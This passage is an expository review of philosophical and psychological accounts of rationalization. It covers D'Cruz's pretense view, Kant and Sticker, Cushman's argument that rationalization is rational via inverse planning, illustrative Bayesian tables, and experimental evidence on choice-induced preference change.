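D'Cruz argues that people can pretend without attending to the fact, so John could be pretending even though rationalizing does not feel like acting in a play and he isn't conscious of playing a part. A method actor preparing for a role may treat things as true of his own life without thinking about what he is doing, although he decided earlier to do it. D'Cruz also imagines a new student who sits with rapt attention in a seminar on "Althusser and Death", understanding little and imitating her stylish classmates. Years later, when she finds a subject she loves, she realizes that she had only been pretending to be interested in the seminar.

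D'Cruz admits that others may think the student in this example sincerely mistook her admiration for her classmates for an interest in Althusser. He is also willing to call rationalization "pretense-like" if readers think that real pretending requires a decision to pretend. A more direct argument is that when somebody exposes a person's rationalization, she feels that she knew all along how flimsy it was, not that she has learned something new. But memory is unreliable here. In Goethals and Reckman's study, students whom discussions had turned against busing remembered having opposed it from the start. A rationalizer who has just lost an argument might similarly mistake her new opinion of her excuse for an old one.

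Other rationalizers seem to have been taken in completely. D'Cruz thinks this can happen through contagion, and that the most skilled rationalizers eventually lose all awareness that their story is false. Unlike an actor, a rationalizer has not marked off his role in advance, so he doesn't know when to stop. A habitual rationalizer with no honest friends may therefore end up deluded. D'Cruz calls this an armchair hypothesis. It explains people who once knew better, but there is little sign that Jones's Baptist, who thought he had examined the evidence fairly, ever did. On D'Cruz's view he would be a biased inquirer like Don, though many people would still say he was rationalizing.

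The arguments for hidden knowledge are also weaker than they look. Our contempt for the Dashwoods is weak evidence that they saw through their own excuses, because we also blame people for failing to notice what they should have, as when a driver doesn't check his mirror. D'Cruz himself calls rationalizing a kind of "culpable negligence". Fanny's cleverness proves little, since it would help her find excuses whether or not she saw through them.

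Avoidance is better evidence. D'Cruz would not be surprised if Fred avoided honest colleagues, and that would suggest he has something to hide. But Mele points out that a husband who believes his wife is faithful may still think there is a significant chance that he is wrong, and that this would be enough to make him behave distrustfully. Fred, too, may only suspect that his excuses are poor. People often believe things while suspecting that their reasons aren't good enough, so if rationalizers only have suspicions, the three claims no longer conflict and we need not say that anyone is pretending.

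Fanatics pose a different problem for the pretense account, which implies that rationalizers will give way under enough pressure, as the Dashwoods might if a clear-eyed friend confronted them. Fanatics often defend their beliefs with rationalizations but hold on to the beliefs when they have no defence left. In a note, D'Cruz calls this an interesting contrast with the people he describes. He could say more, because he distinguishes pretending to deliberate from the pretense that results. A fanatic might truly believe his conclusion and pretend only that his arguments support it. Philip, the professor who replaced each refuted defence of slavery with another, may have been like this. But if so, a person can rationalize without giving way under pressure, and Fred, who has an answer to every criticism, would be hard to tell apart from a fanatic.

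### Between inquiry and pretense

D'Cruz thinks a train of thought can be partly honest and partly pretense, because deliberation takes time and a person may rationalize for only part of it. For example, a married couple discuss whose elderly parents are frailer when they are really negotiating which parents to visit next. One mentions cataracts and the other an irregular heartbeat. These illnesses are real, and if one parent urgently needed bypass surgery, that would settle whom to visit.

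Elsewhere D'Cruz imagines a detective who follows every lead except those that might point to his own son, which he dismisses with a feeble excuse. At the other extreme, a meat-eating student in one of D'Cruz's classes argued that vegetarianism was immoral because plant-eating animals would starve if humans ate only plants. A classmate exposed the pretense just by asking whether he really thought so.

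D'Cruz therefore asks how willing the person is to have others examine each consideration. The detective would welcome questions about most of his work but resent questions about his son. This makes rationalizing a matter of degree and weakens D'Cruz's contrast between Don and Fred. If Fred would listen to some criticisms but not others, he is partly doing what Don does.

### Who is rationalizing?

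Kant treated rationalizing, or *vernünfteln*, as a form of self-deception. According to Piper's *Pseudorationality*, Kant thought self-deception was a more pressing problem for moral people than weakness of will. A weak-willed person knows what she ought to do and that she has failed to do it. But the more she values knowing her own faults, the more tempted she will be to deceive herself about what her duties are and whether she has met them. Piper uses Kant's term "pseudorationality" for a broader habit of distorting whatever we can't make sense of so that we still seem rational to ourselves. Piper also argues that nobody can notice, at a given moment, that she holds contradictory beliefs. If so, a self-deceiver could know the truth and deny it without being disturbed by the contradiction.

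A critic who accuses someone of deceiving himself about morality has to assume something about what that person really knows. Kant accused the popular philosophers and other moral theorists of rationalizing. In *Who is Rationalising?*, Sticker points out that they could have accused him in return, because Kant had no test for rationalizing that did not depend on a moral theory. Act-consequentialists, who judge each act by its results, might even have the stronger case.

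Kant held that one may not lie even to a murderer who asks where one's friend is hiding. A Kantian may think that anyone who defends the lie is making a convenient exception, and a consequentialist may think that Kant is finding lofty reasons to avoid doing wrong himself while his friend dies. The dispute continues in psychology, where Joshua Greene, as D'Cruz reports, holds that much moral reasoning is rationalization and that duty-based ethical theories are more prone to it than consequentialism.

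Sticker proposes to examine clear abuses of reason to find standards of minimally decent reasoning that do not depend on any particular moral theory. John and Fanny Dashwood's arguments include several such abuses. A Kantian will say that John must keep his promise, and a consequentialist that the money would do more good in the hands of the poorer women, but both can see without a theory that having no carriage does not make the women comfortable, and that Fanny has no evidence that the father was light-headed. One bad argument would prove little, but every argument that changes the couple's plan changes it in their favour, and honest mistakes would probably not be so one-sided.

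Such a pattern is good evidence of bias, but it isn't evidence that the couple knew better. Don's hope could have biased all his judgements about the referees in the same direction without his noticing. To show that Kant or a consequentialist is deceiving himself in Audi's sense, a critic needs a different kind of evidence, such as an objection that the philosopher understands well but always deliberately avoids discussing.

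## The argument that rationalization teaches us what to value

The accounts so far treat rationalizing as a fault and disagree about where the fault lies. In *Rationalization is rational*, the psychologist Cushman (2020) asked why people would have evolved to do it at all. Someone can clearly gain by telling other people a flattering story about what he did, but it is harder to see what he gains by believing it, since the belief can't change a past act. Cushman proposed that believing such stories is useful because they often contain good advice about what to do next.

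Cushman uses the word more broadly than the critics of rationalization do. In his sense, a person who rationalizes has already acted, thinks up the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational, and often adopts them. This doesn't require a wish, a weak argument or self-deception. In ordinary rational action, the beliefs and desires come first and lead to the act. For example, you might shoot a man because you believe he is about to kill you and you want to live, whereas a rationalizer shoots him and then concludes that he must have been dangerous.

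This looks like a terrible way to learn when the example is a shooting. Cushman compares it more favorably to the case of Jason Bourne, the film character who has lost his memory and finds that he can strip and aim a gun. Bourne doesn't remember his training, but he can learn what it prepared him for by noticing what he does.

### Acting well without reasoning

The argument starts from the claim that reasoning controls only part of what we do. Reasoning here means planning, or working out from one's beliefs which act would best satisfy one's desires. Instincts, habits and social norms also influence us, and more directly. When an infant crawls to the edge of a drop and pulls back, it is following an instinct. As Cushman describes it, the infant neither believes that heights are dangerous nor wants to avoid a fall.

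The next premise is that these influences are adaptive on the whole, meaning they tend to help people survive and reproduce. Natural selection shapes instincts, cultural evolution shapes norms, and reward and punishment shape habits. Infants pull back from drops because drops have long been dangerous to them. The instinct therefore carries information that the infant can't yet reason with.

Suppose the infant then notices that it has pulled back, and forms a belief or desire that would have made this sensible, such as the belief that heights are dangerous or the desire to stay away from them. Neither was its reason for pulling back, but the belief is true and the desire is useful. Cushman argues that this is not a coincidence, because if the processes behind our unreasoned acts are adaptive, the beliefs that would have justified those acts will usually be true, and adopting them will usually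 improve our later reasoning.

The infant's instinct already keeps it away from the edge, but believing that heights are dangerous gives it more flexibility. A child with this belief who sees her baby brother crawling towards the stairs can work out that she should move him, whereas an instinct to pull back wouldn't help her. Cushman calls this kind of transfer of information from one system that guides action to another *representational exchange*. It can also go the other way, as when a skier walks a course, rehearses it in her mind, and later skis it too fast to think.

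His example of a norm comes from research by Henrich and Henrich in Fiji, where a taboo forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain kinds of seafood. Most of these foods are toxic and especially risky for fetuses and infants. The women don't know this in any detail, and most of them avoid the foods simply because of the norm. A woman who rationalizes her own avoidance may conclude that the foods are dangerous. She can then infer, for example, that she shouldn't give them to her baby or to sick people, which the taboo doesn't cover.

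Habits are a harder case, because we form them from the same experiences and rewards that inform our reasoning. A man who habitually eats cake and concludes that he likes cake has learned nothing new. Cushman replies that a habit can outlast the memories behind it. You may know that you liked a restaurant without remembering anything you ate there. He also argues that habit and planning estimate value differently. In a game, planning means trying to imagine which moves will lead to a win, while habits form when a win strengthens the moves that came before it. When looking ahead is difficult, as it is in chess, a player's habit may reflect the value of a move even if the player has never worked that value out.

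He illustrates this with a tennis player who habitually runs to the net after serving. When asked why, she says she was trying to win the point quickly while her opponent was off balance. She may never have had that aim, but once she adopts it, she can use it to plan. She can look for other ways to keep an opponent off balance, or stay back against someone who is good at lobbing the ball over her head.

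The argument fails for acts that come from neither sound reasoning nor an adaptive process. In another of Cushman's examples, you want cookies, believe they are in the kitchen, and walk into the living room. If you then decide that you didn't want cookies, or that they must be in the living room, you add a false belief to the original mistake. He agrees that rationalizing would do harm if all our acts were either well reasoned or simple errors. So the case for rationalizing depends on how many of our unreasoned acts are like the infant's and how many are like the walk to the living room, which we can't learn from his examples.

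He also concedes that adaptive processes go wrong. The Fijian taboo covers some harmless species related to the toxic ones, and a woman who rationalizes avoiding those will form a false belief. Instincts can be out of date because the world changes faster than natural selection can update them. Cushman claims only that rationalizing is beneficial on average and over time. This is the first of two senses in which he calls rationalization rational, and this sense would apply even if people formed their new beliefs very crudely.

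### Working back from the act

The second sense concerns how people choose among the many beliefs that would explain an act. Cushman imagines a woman who knows nothing about snakes and instinctively recoils from one. She could explain her reaction by supposing that snakes bite, but also by supposing that they breathe fire or shoot crossbows. To be useful, rationalizing has to favour the first explanation.

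It will do so if it resembles *inverse planning*, which means inferring the beliefs and desires that would have made an observed act rational. Psychologists use this idea to model how we understand other people, and computer scientists use a version of it, *inverse reinforcement learning*, to work out what someone is trying to achieve from what he does. In symbols, where h is a hypothesis that would explain the act:

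P(h | act) ∝ P(act | h) × P(h)

P(h) is how probable the hypothesis was before the act. P(act | h) is how probable the act would be if the hypothesis were true and the person acted rationally on it. Multiplying them gives a score for each hypothesis, and dividing each score by the sum of the scores gives P(h | act), the probability of the hypothesis given the act. The sign ∝ ("is proportional to") means that the formula leaves out this division.

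Some invented numbers show how this works for the snake. Suppose the woman begins by thinking it most likely that snakes are harmless.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of recoiling if true | Score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snakes bite | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.180 | 0.81 |
| Snakes shoot crossbows | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Snakes are harmless | 0.799 | 0.05 | 0.040 | 0.18 |

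The crossbow hypothesis explains her recoil slightly better than the biting hypothesis does, but its probability remains negligible because she already knows that animals can't use crossbows. Her only new evidence is that she recoiled, and she is now about 81 per cent sure that snakes bite.

The same formula works for desires. Suppose she considers whether she wants to keep away from snakes (0.1 beforehand), wants to keep away from everything long and thin (0.01, because she handles ropes happily), or has no such desire (0.89). If she would recoil with probability 0.9 given either desire and 0.05 given neither, the probabilities after she recoils are about 0.63, 0.06 and 0.31. A belief and a desire can also be alternative explanations of the same recoil, since someone who thinks that snakes bite needs no special dislike of them to jump. Cushman therefore writes the formula for both together,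 as P(d, b | a) ∝ P(a | d, b) × P(d, b), where d stands for desires, b for beliefs and a for the act.

These calculations assume that the woman recoiled because of what she believed or wanted, but she recoiled by instinct and would have done so whatever she thought about snakes. If we put 0.9 in every row of the table, the inference leaves the probabilities unchanged and she learns nothing. It changes her mind only because she treats an instinct as a reasoned act. Cushman accepts this and calls rationalization a "useful fiction".

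One could reach the same conclusion without the fiction. A biologist who noticed herself recoiling from a snake might reason that people probably have this instinct because snakes killed many of their ancestors, and infer that some snakes are dangerous. Her conclusion would be true and her reasoning sound. But an infant can't reason like this, and most adults don't stop to ask which of their reactions are instincts. The fiction leads them to roughly the same conclusion with much less knowledge.

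It also makes them treat false alarms as evidence. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 0.001 probability that hoses are dangerous, and then jumps at a garden hose. With the same chances of recoiling as before, her probability rises to about 0.02. The jump does little harm because she already knows a lot about hoses. If she jumped at an unfamiliar but harmless insect, she might acquire a lasting false belief from a single jump.

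Cushman doesn't claim that people do this arithmetic. A much simpler process could give roughly the same results, just as a person can catch a ball without solving equations. His second sense of "rational" describes the form of the inference, which the actual process may only approximate.

### Bem, Festinger and the making of desires

Cushman argues that the mind constructs new beliefs and desires where none existed. On his view, the woman with the snake is not discovering that she had been afraid of snakes all along. Similarly, the tennis player who says she was trying to keep her opponent off balance has not uncovered a hidden plan, and what she says is false as an account of the last point.

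Here he disagrees with the psychologist Daryl Bem, whose *self-perception theory* of 1967 holds that we learn about our own attitudes much as we learn about other people's, by observing behavior. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, illustrate this with a shopper who can't tell whether she likes a brand of shampoo but remembers buying it. She decides she must have had a good reason and buys it again, having forgotten that she was in a hurry the first time or that the shampoo was on offer.

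Cushman keeps Bem's idea that we interpret ourselves and other people in the same way. A Fijian mother could conclude that a food is dangerous from her own avoidance of it, or from her neighbours' avoidance if she assumes they know something she doesn't. He thinks Bem was wrong to hold that only a person's view of her own attitudes changes. On Bem's view, the shopper would merely describe herself differently, but people who have chosen an object later choose it more often, which suggests that their preference itself has changed. People also find it unpleasant to act against their own attitudes, a feeling that has no role in Bem's theory.

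Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance explains rationalization as a way to relieve discomfort. A person can't undo an act that conflicts with what she believes or wants, so she changes the belief or the desire. Cushman thinks there is strong evidence that rationalization works this way. But he objects that the theory doesn't explain why we should have such a motive, just as saying that we eat because we are hungry doesn't explain why hunger evolved. Dissonance could be the feeling that gets people to rationalize, and natural selection could have left us with that feeling because rationalizing produces useful beliefs.

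If he is right, a reason that did not produce an act can still produce later ones. The tennis player cites an aim that played no part in her run to the net, so the causal-inefficacy account is right that her explanation of the run is faulty. But if she adopts the aim, it becomes one of her operative reasons in the next match. This resembles basis shifting, in which a person keeps an old belief but gains better grounds for it, except that she keeps a habit and gains a purpose for it.

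Cushman calls a desire useful if it promotes biological fitness, which leaves open whether the desire is worth having. He mentions that people may seek revenge by instinct and then plan it by reasoning. Suppose a man hits someone who insulted him, and concludes that he values his honour. The instinct may well have helped his ancestors by making others afraid to provoke them. That gives him some reason to expect revenge to work for him too, but it doesn't show that he ought to care more about honour than about the person he hit. The argument is stronger for beliefs, because a belief that promotes survival by matching the facts is also true, and there is no equally simple link between surviving and wanting the right things.

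### Choosing something and then liking it more

The argument is meant to explain why people change their preferences to fit their acts, so it matters whether they do. Much of the evidence comes from a method Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. People rate several items, choose between two they rated about equally, such as a toaster and a radio, and then rate everything again. They tend to rate the item they chose higher than before and the one they rejected lower. Stafford puts the average change in Brehm's own experiment, which had about thirty people in each group, at about 0.9 points on an 8-point scale.

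Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, tried to rule out the possibility that people were choosing what they already preferred. Twenty-one participants rated eighty holiday destinations from 1 (unhappy to go there) to 6 (extremely happy). The experimenters then told them that the study was about subliminal decisions and that the names of two destinations would flash on the screen for two milliseconds, but only meaningless symbols appeared. Participants pressed a left or right button to show which destination they preferred. The computer then displayed two names, with a star above the one they had supposedly picked.

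When participants rated the destinations again, they rated the "chosen" ones higher than before, but their ratings of the "rejected" ones had not changed. In a second experiment, 19 people watched a computer choose for them and pressed a button to report its choice, and their ratings did not change. Sharot and colleagues worried that the symbols in the first experiment, which look like those used in place of swear words, might have made those choices more exciting. They therefore tested a third group of 20 with both the symbols and the computer choosing, and again found no change.

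It seems irrational to prefer Greece to Thailand because one pressed the left button, and Cushman presents the result as one of the hard cases his theory has to explain. But the participants had been misled into believing that the button press expressed a preference formed below awareness. For someone who believes that, having picked Greece is some evidence of liking Greece. A computer's random choice gives no such evidence. The results are therefore close to what inverse planning would predict for participants who believed what they were told, although Sharot and colleagues point out that Festinger's and Bem's theories can also explain them.

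The change was also tiny. Stafford reads it as about 0.07 points on the 6-point scale, or roughly one per cent, and objects to calling this a gross error. He raises the same objection about larger effects, including the one in the boring-task experiment that Kunda cites. People in such experiments adjust a number and rarely switch to the opposite opinion. He grants that rationalization may be a strong force in ordinary life that laboratories capture only weakly, but says the experiments don't establish this.

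Small changes in ratings are a bigger problem for Cushman's description of the evidence than for his theory. If you can barely choose between Greece and Thailand, picking one tells you very little about how much you would enjoy it, so a sensible inference from the choice should change your rating only slightly. A large change would look more like the irrationality that he wants to explain away. But the theory doesn't predict how large the change should be, so an effect several times the size would also have fit it.

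### What a choice already reveals

A more serious objection is that Brehm's method would show a change even if choosing had no effect. Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, point out that ratings are imprecise. If a woman gives a toaster and a radio the same rating and then chooses the toaster, she probably liked the toaster a little more all along. When she rates them again, the toaster will probably come out higher, because her second ratings are another rough measure of the same preference. The researcher then attributes the gap between the ratings to her choice.

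The mistake is easiest to see in a study by Egan, Santos and Bloom that Cushman cites as evidence that the effect appears early in life and in other primates. They offered four-year-olds and monkeys three things, A, B and C, that they seemed to like equally. Children who had picked A over B then chose between B and C, and took B 37 per cent of the time. Children whom the experimenters had simply given A took B 53 per cent of the time. It looks as if rejecting B made children like it less.

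But there are six possible orders of preference among three things, and a child who picks A over B probably has one of the three that put A above B: ABC, ACB or CAB. In two of those three, C also comes above B. So we should expect children who picked A to take B only about a third of the time, even if choosing didn't change what they liked. Chen and Risen conclude that the 37 per cent is no evidence of a change.

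To measure the problem directly, they had eighty students rank fifteen art prints, rank them again later, and choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half made this choice between the two rankings, as in Brehm's method. The other half chose after the second ranking, when the choice could no longer affect how they ranked the prints. For each group, they added the number of places the chosen print rose to the number the rejected print fell. The total was 2.20 for students who chose between the rankings and 1.75 for those who chose afterward, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the apparent effect of choosing therefore showed up even when students had not yet chosen.

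Participants in this experiment made a dozen choices but expected to receive only one poster, so perhaps they felt little need to justify any one choice. Chen and Risen repeated the experiment with a hundred people who were sure to get the poster they chose. This time the figures were 1.94 for those who chose first and 0.94 for those who chose last. If choosing had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about six times in a hundred. The result suggests that choosing may matter, but about half of the apparent effect appeared in people who had not yet chosen.

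Alós-Ferrer and Shi reply in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof of their criticism is incorrect as stated, though part of it can be saved. They add that researchers have found the same effect with designs that should be free of the flaw, such as blind choice. Their objection to the proof weakens the claim that the flaw must always produce an apparent change, but the experiments with art prints don't depend on the proof.

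### Later tests

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people whose preferences never changed and found that Brehm's method still showed a change. In four studies that had dealt with this problem, the average effect of choice on preference was 0.26 standard deviations, against 0.61 in an earlier review that did not correct for it. They also note that the change in the blind-choice study differed significantly from that in the computer-choice group only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction.

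A larger review, *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, is more favourable. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations, probably between 0.32 and 0.49. They found no sign that publication bias had inflated it. This is good evidence that choosing affects preferences, though by less than psychologists believed for fifty years.

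Preferences may change during deliberation, before a choice is made. *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets* describes this change as "value refinement" and observes that most theories of decision making ignore it. If someone who has rated two holidays equally thinks harder about them when she has to pick one, she may realize that she would prefer Greece and pick it for that reason. She has then learned her preference by deliberating, before she had a choice to rationalize. *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework* reports that the effect is robust and especially large when choices are difficult, which fits this explanation as well as it fits dissonance. The blind-choice experiment is harder to explain this way because participants didn't see the options until they had chosen.

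Alós-Ferrer and Granic looked for the effect in choices with real money and found none. In a large, preregistered online experiment, people first chose between a target lottery and another that was, by design, obviously better or worse. If the target paid £10 half the time, for example, nearly everyone would choose it over a lottery that paid £5 half the time and reject it for one that paid £15 half the time. The participants then chose between the target and a third lottery that was neither clearly better nor worse. They picked the target almost equally often whether they had earlier taken it or rejected it.

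This result counts against the idea that people like whatever they have chosen, but much less against inverse planning. Almost anybody would take £10 over £5, however they feel about lotteries like the target, so we can't infer their tastes from the choice. In the formula, the act is equally likely under every hypothesis, so the probabilities don't change. Participants may also have had little left to learn, because a lottery's prizes and odds are fully shown on the screen, unlike the pleasures of a holiday in Thailand.

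The other main dissonance method did badly in a large replication. People write an essay against their own opinion, and some feel free to refuse while others feel they have little choice. Festinger's theory predicts that those who felt free will change their opinions more, because they can't excuse the essay as something they had to write. Vaidis, Sleegers and their colleagues tested this prediction in many laboratories in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024). *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* describes the result as a failed replication that casts doubt on the method, but suggests that the laboratory settings or changes over time might be responsible. The result is a problem for Cushman's confidence that dissonance explains how people come to rationalize. It is less of a problem for his claim about what rationalizing is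 for, which could be true even if some other mechanism produces rationalization.

None of these experiments tests that claim directly, because none measures whether people make better decisions after changing their preferences. Choices between two toasters, or between two holidays people cannot see, also provide little evidence about instincts, habits or norms. Sharot and colleagues suggest instead that the function of liking what we have chosen is to keep us from dwelling on the alternatives or constantly changing our minds. They expect this to happen even when someone picks a destination by sticking a pin in a map.

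Choosing a holiday destination by throwing a pin can distinguish the two explanations. If people rationalize to learn from their acts, a traveller who knows that chance picked Portugal should like it no more than before, since a random choice carries no information about holidays. If they rationalize to stick to their decisions, she should like it more, by about as much as if she had chosen it herself. A fair test would let her throw the pin herself, because a computer's choice might neither inform nor commit her. It would also help to compare her with someone who books the same resort every summer out of habit, whose ratings should rise most if rationalizing extracts information stored in habits.

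## Whether that argument covers self-serving excuses

Dana kept the $20 because she wanted it, and it is hard to see what useful instinct, norm or habit could have been guiding her. In a commentary published with Cushman's article, Ellis and Schwitzgebel object that he leaves out cases like hers, which may be the paradigm of rationalization. His rationalizer explains an act she has already performed, whereas Dana can still return the money when she persuades herself that keeping it is fine, and that judgement licenses her to keep it.

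Ellis and Schwitzgebel accept that people also rationalize in the way Cushman describes and may benefit from it. But they doubt that a theory about passing on the information in instincts and habits explains excuses like Dana's, and they worry that praising rationalization as useful hides the harm such excuses do.

### What Dana could learn from keeping the money

If we set aside the order of events, Dana could try to learn from having kept the money, as the woman who recoiled from a snake learned from recoiling. Suppose she starts with a probability of 0.3 that keeping it is fine. She would keep it with probability 0.9 if it were fine and, because she likes money, with probability 0.8 if it were wrong. The probability that it is fine and she keeps it is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the probability that it is wrong and she keeps it is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Dividing 0.27 by the total of 0.83 gives a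 new probability of about 0.33 that keeping it is fine.

Dana has learned almost nothing about whether keeping the money was innocent, because she wanted it and would probably have kept it either way. Her choice does show that she likes money, but she already knew that. The woman who recoiled from the snake learned a lot because she thought she would be unlikely to recoil from something harmless. Cushman allows for something similar to Dana's case when he predicts that a person who jumps at a rubber snake will dismiss the jump as a misfire and not conclude that rubber snakes are dangerous.

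She can become much more confident by flattering herself. Suppose she believes that she rarely does wrong, and so that there was only a 0.05 probability she would have kept the money if doing so were wrong. Her confidence that keeping it was not wrong then rises from 0.3 to 0.89. In effect, she reasons that because she is not a thief, keeping the money can't have been theft.

An experiment that Quilty-Dunn describes in another commentary may involve this kind of reasoning. People who chose to give electric shocks to someone for wrong answers came to like that person less, but not if their own self-esteem had just been lowered. Quilty-Dunn takes this as evidence that rationalizing protects our good opinion of ourselves. The formula predicts the same pattern, though, because someone who has just come to think badly of herself finds it easier to believe that she hurt a likeable person. Either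 way, a participant's lower opinion of the victim is only as reliable as her opinion of herself.

Another of his examples is harder to explain as inference. People who had just eaten beef jerky were less inclined to believe that cows have emotions than people who had eaten cashews. Most people will eat a snack they are offered whatever they think about cows, so they should have learned almost nothing about cows' emotions from eating it.

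### Constructing a value

Cushman might answer that the calculation treats Dana as if she were finding something out, whereas he thinks rationalizing creates new beliefs and desires. Perhaps she had no settled view about who should pay for a cashier's mistake. If she now adopts the view that the cashier should, she can't be misreporting an older view.

This is a good answer as far as Dana's desires go. If she comes to care that people bear the cost of their own mistakes, she does care about it from then on. But she also concluded that she *may* keep the money, and believing that doesn't make it true. Even if morality depended only on each person's own standards, her conclusion would still be wrong, because by the standards she applies to strangers she should have given the money back.

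The answer also creates a difficulty for Cushman. The formula explains why the woman concludes that snakes bite and not that they shoot crossbows. If constructed values must meet the same test, Dana's new principle does badly, since she would probably have kept the money without it. If they don't, she could just as well have constructed a duty to punish newspaper sellers, and we lose the reason for expecting constructed values to be useful.

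### Two kinds of rationalization

In his response to the commentaries, Cushman accepts that there are at least two kinds of rationalization, and he borrows names for them from Ullman, another commentator. *Self-serving* rationalization is motivated reasoning, in which we invent flattering explanations to convince ourselves or others that we did the right thing. *Self-benefitting* rationalization passes information between the systems that guide action, and it generally improves reasoning, whereas the self-serving kind makes it worse. His defence therefore no longer covers Dana, and he regrets having given both kinds the same name.

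He leaves open whether self-serving excuses share a mechanism with the rationalization that helps people learn from their habits. The answer matters to anyone deciding how hard to fight her own excuses. If the mechanisms are separate, she could stop making excuses and lose nothing, but if one mechanism produces both, she might also stop learning from her habits.

D'Cruz raises this question in his commentary by distinguishing rationalization that extracts information from rationalization that starts from wishful thinking. He imagines a man who hides his growing credit card debt from his wife and tells himself that the truth would make her unbearably anxious. If the man comes to believe this, he may fail to see what he has done wrong even when his marriage is at stake. D'Cruz points out that Cushman's claim that rationalization is beneficial on average is a conjecture about how common each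 kind is.

In their commentary, Brody and Costa also cite evidence of harm, reviewing studies that link rationalization to shoplifting, child abuse and murder. Cushman replies that fear is generally useful even though anxiety disorders involve too much of it, and that researchers might find good effects of rationalization if they looked for them. They could ask, for instance, whether people who rationalize their charitable acts go on to be more generous. This is a fair reply, but it is not evidence that they do, and Saxe and Nettle complain that Cushman offers surprisingly little evidence. They suggest testing whether training people to rationalize improves their later plans and whether preventing them from rationalizing makes their plans worse, as should happen if he is right.

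His best evidence comes from research that De Neys describes, on word problems with a tempting wrong answer. Good reasoners often give the right answer by intuition and find a sound explanation only after thinking about it. But anyone can check the answers to these problems, and a person who had guessed wrong would have trouble justifying the guess, whereas Dana easily justified her excuses.

### Excuses that come first

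Several commentators agree with Ellis and Schwitzgebel that people often rationalize before they act, as Owen did when he wanted to stay in bed. In *Antecedent rationalization*, Sievers (2020) imagines a prehistoric woman who wants to hide some of her group's food. She plays down the chance of being caught and exaggerates how many others do the same, until she can steal the food against her better judgement. Sievers thinks that Cushman's theory can expand to include such cases.

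Cushman agrees that the argument must cover self-serving excuses. In his example, a diner habitually has cake for dessert but has reason to choose tea, since he has already eaten plenty. He then reflects that it is Lisa's birthday and that she would be disappointed if he had no cake, so his reasons now fit his habit. Cushman notes that the diner could instead keep his reasons and learn to choose tea. He proposes that we should adjust whichever of the two, habit or reasoning, is less likely to recommend the right act. Deciding which system to trust is called *metacontrol*, and he hopes that existing research on it will explain how people make the choice.

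This changes the theory a good deal. A person who has already acted can only adjust her beliefs and desires to fit the act, but a person who only has an urge must decide whether she should act on it. Dana's urge to keep the money is a poor guide to whether she may, and her opinion of strangers who do the same is a better one, because she has nothing to gain by it. On the amended theory, she should have kept that opinion and let it weaken the urge. Cushman can therefore say what was wrong with her reasoning without claiming that she was dishonest or knew better.

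### Whether old instincts suit new choices

An instinct, habit or norm deserves trust only if it has worked in circumstances like the present ones. Weinberg and Weinberg doubt that ours meet this condition for choices such as what education to get, how to save for retirement and whom to marry. These choices differ greatly from those our ancestors faced, and people make them too rarely to learn good habits from the results. But the Weinbergs leave the question open, because errors can cancel out. An overconfident investor takes too many risks and one who is too afraid of short-term losses takes too few, so someone with both faults may do better than someone with only one.

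Even the Fijian taboo is a less clear example than it seemed. Dahl and Waltzer point out that, in interviews, most of the mothers said the forbidden foods were dangerous to their babies, and many gave other reasons for avoiding them, such as social disapproval, so they were not simply following a norm. Someone defending Cushman could say that rationalizing a taboo would produce exactly these beliefs, but we would need to know whether the mothers avoided the foods before they believed them dangerous.

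Graham raises the moral version of the problem. Values that helped our ancestors survive may still be wrong, and whole groups can rationalize their actions. He mentions manifest destiny, the doctrine that the United States was bound to spread across the continent, as a rationalization of slavery and the genocide of Native Americans. A shared story like this can make a group loyal and orderly even if it is false.

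Cushman concedes this. He says that many traditions are morally abhorrent, as is blind respect for them, and that the balance between intuition and reasoning that suited our ancestors may not suit a faster-changing world. But he defends a weaker claim with the example of a girl who feels no inclination to do as others do. Given a recipe for bread, she doesn't assume that the yeast, the kneading or even the oven serves any purpose, and works out her own method. Most of us would rather eat bread made by an apprentice who followed the recipe.

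This is a good reason to take customs seriously, but it is weaker for moral customs than for recipes because the people who follow a bad moral custom may not be the ones it hurts. A baker who leaves out the yeast gets a flat loaf and learns from it, but slave-owners could keep up a terrible custom for generations because other people suffered the harm. The argument also doesn't help Dana, since giving back money that isn't yours is an old custom too.

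### Learning or being predictable

People may rationalize for some purpose other than learning. Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka (2020), in *Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy*, cite a study in which arguments that changed people's minds about whether the death penalty was morally defensible also changed their views on whether it deterred crime. In a study of their own, people thought a child left alone was in more danger if the parent had gone to meet a lover than if the parent had gone to work, although the child's circumstances were the same. In both studies, people adjusted a factual belief to fit a moral judgement, which did not make the belief more accurate. Stanford and colleagues suggest that the benefit is coherence, which makes a person easier to predict and so more attractive to cooperate with.

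They also argue that learning from one's own acts could escalate. A woman walking her dog takes the road instead of the river path, without quite knowing why, and decides that the river must be dangerous. The next day the same impulses influence her again, and so does her new fear. Her reluctance is still greater than her fear explains, so she becomes more afraid, and eventually the path terrifies her.

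This could happen quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she starts with a probability of 0.1 that the river is dangerous, and thinks she would take the road with probability 0.9 if it were and 0.6 if it weren't. After one walk, the probability is 0.14. After ten, it is 0.86, though nothing has happened at the river, because she has treated one aversion as ten pieces of evidence. Cushman doesn't address this objection in his response. He could say that a well-designed mind would stop drawing conclusions from an impulse it had already taken into account, but the theory would then have to include a way of tracking which impulses those were.

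Altay and Mercier argue that rationalizing mainly protects our reputations. They cite experiments in which people were less likely to feel dissonance, and to rationalize, when they had acted in private. This is somewhat hard for Cushman to explain, because people should be able to learn about as much from their own acts whether or not anyone is watching. But nobody was watching Dana when she walked away. Altay and Mercier could reply that she was preparing a defence in case she needed one, though an explanation that fits both public and private acts is hard to test.

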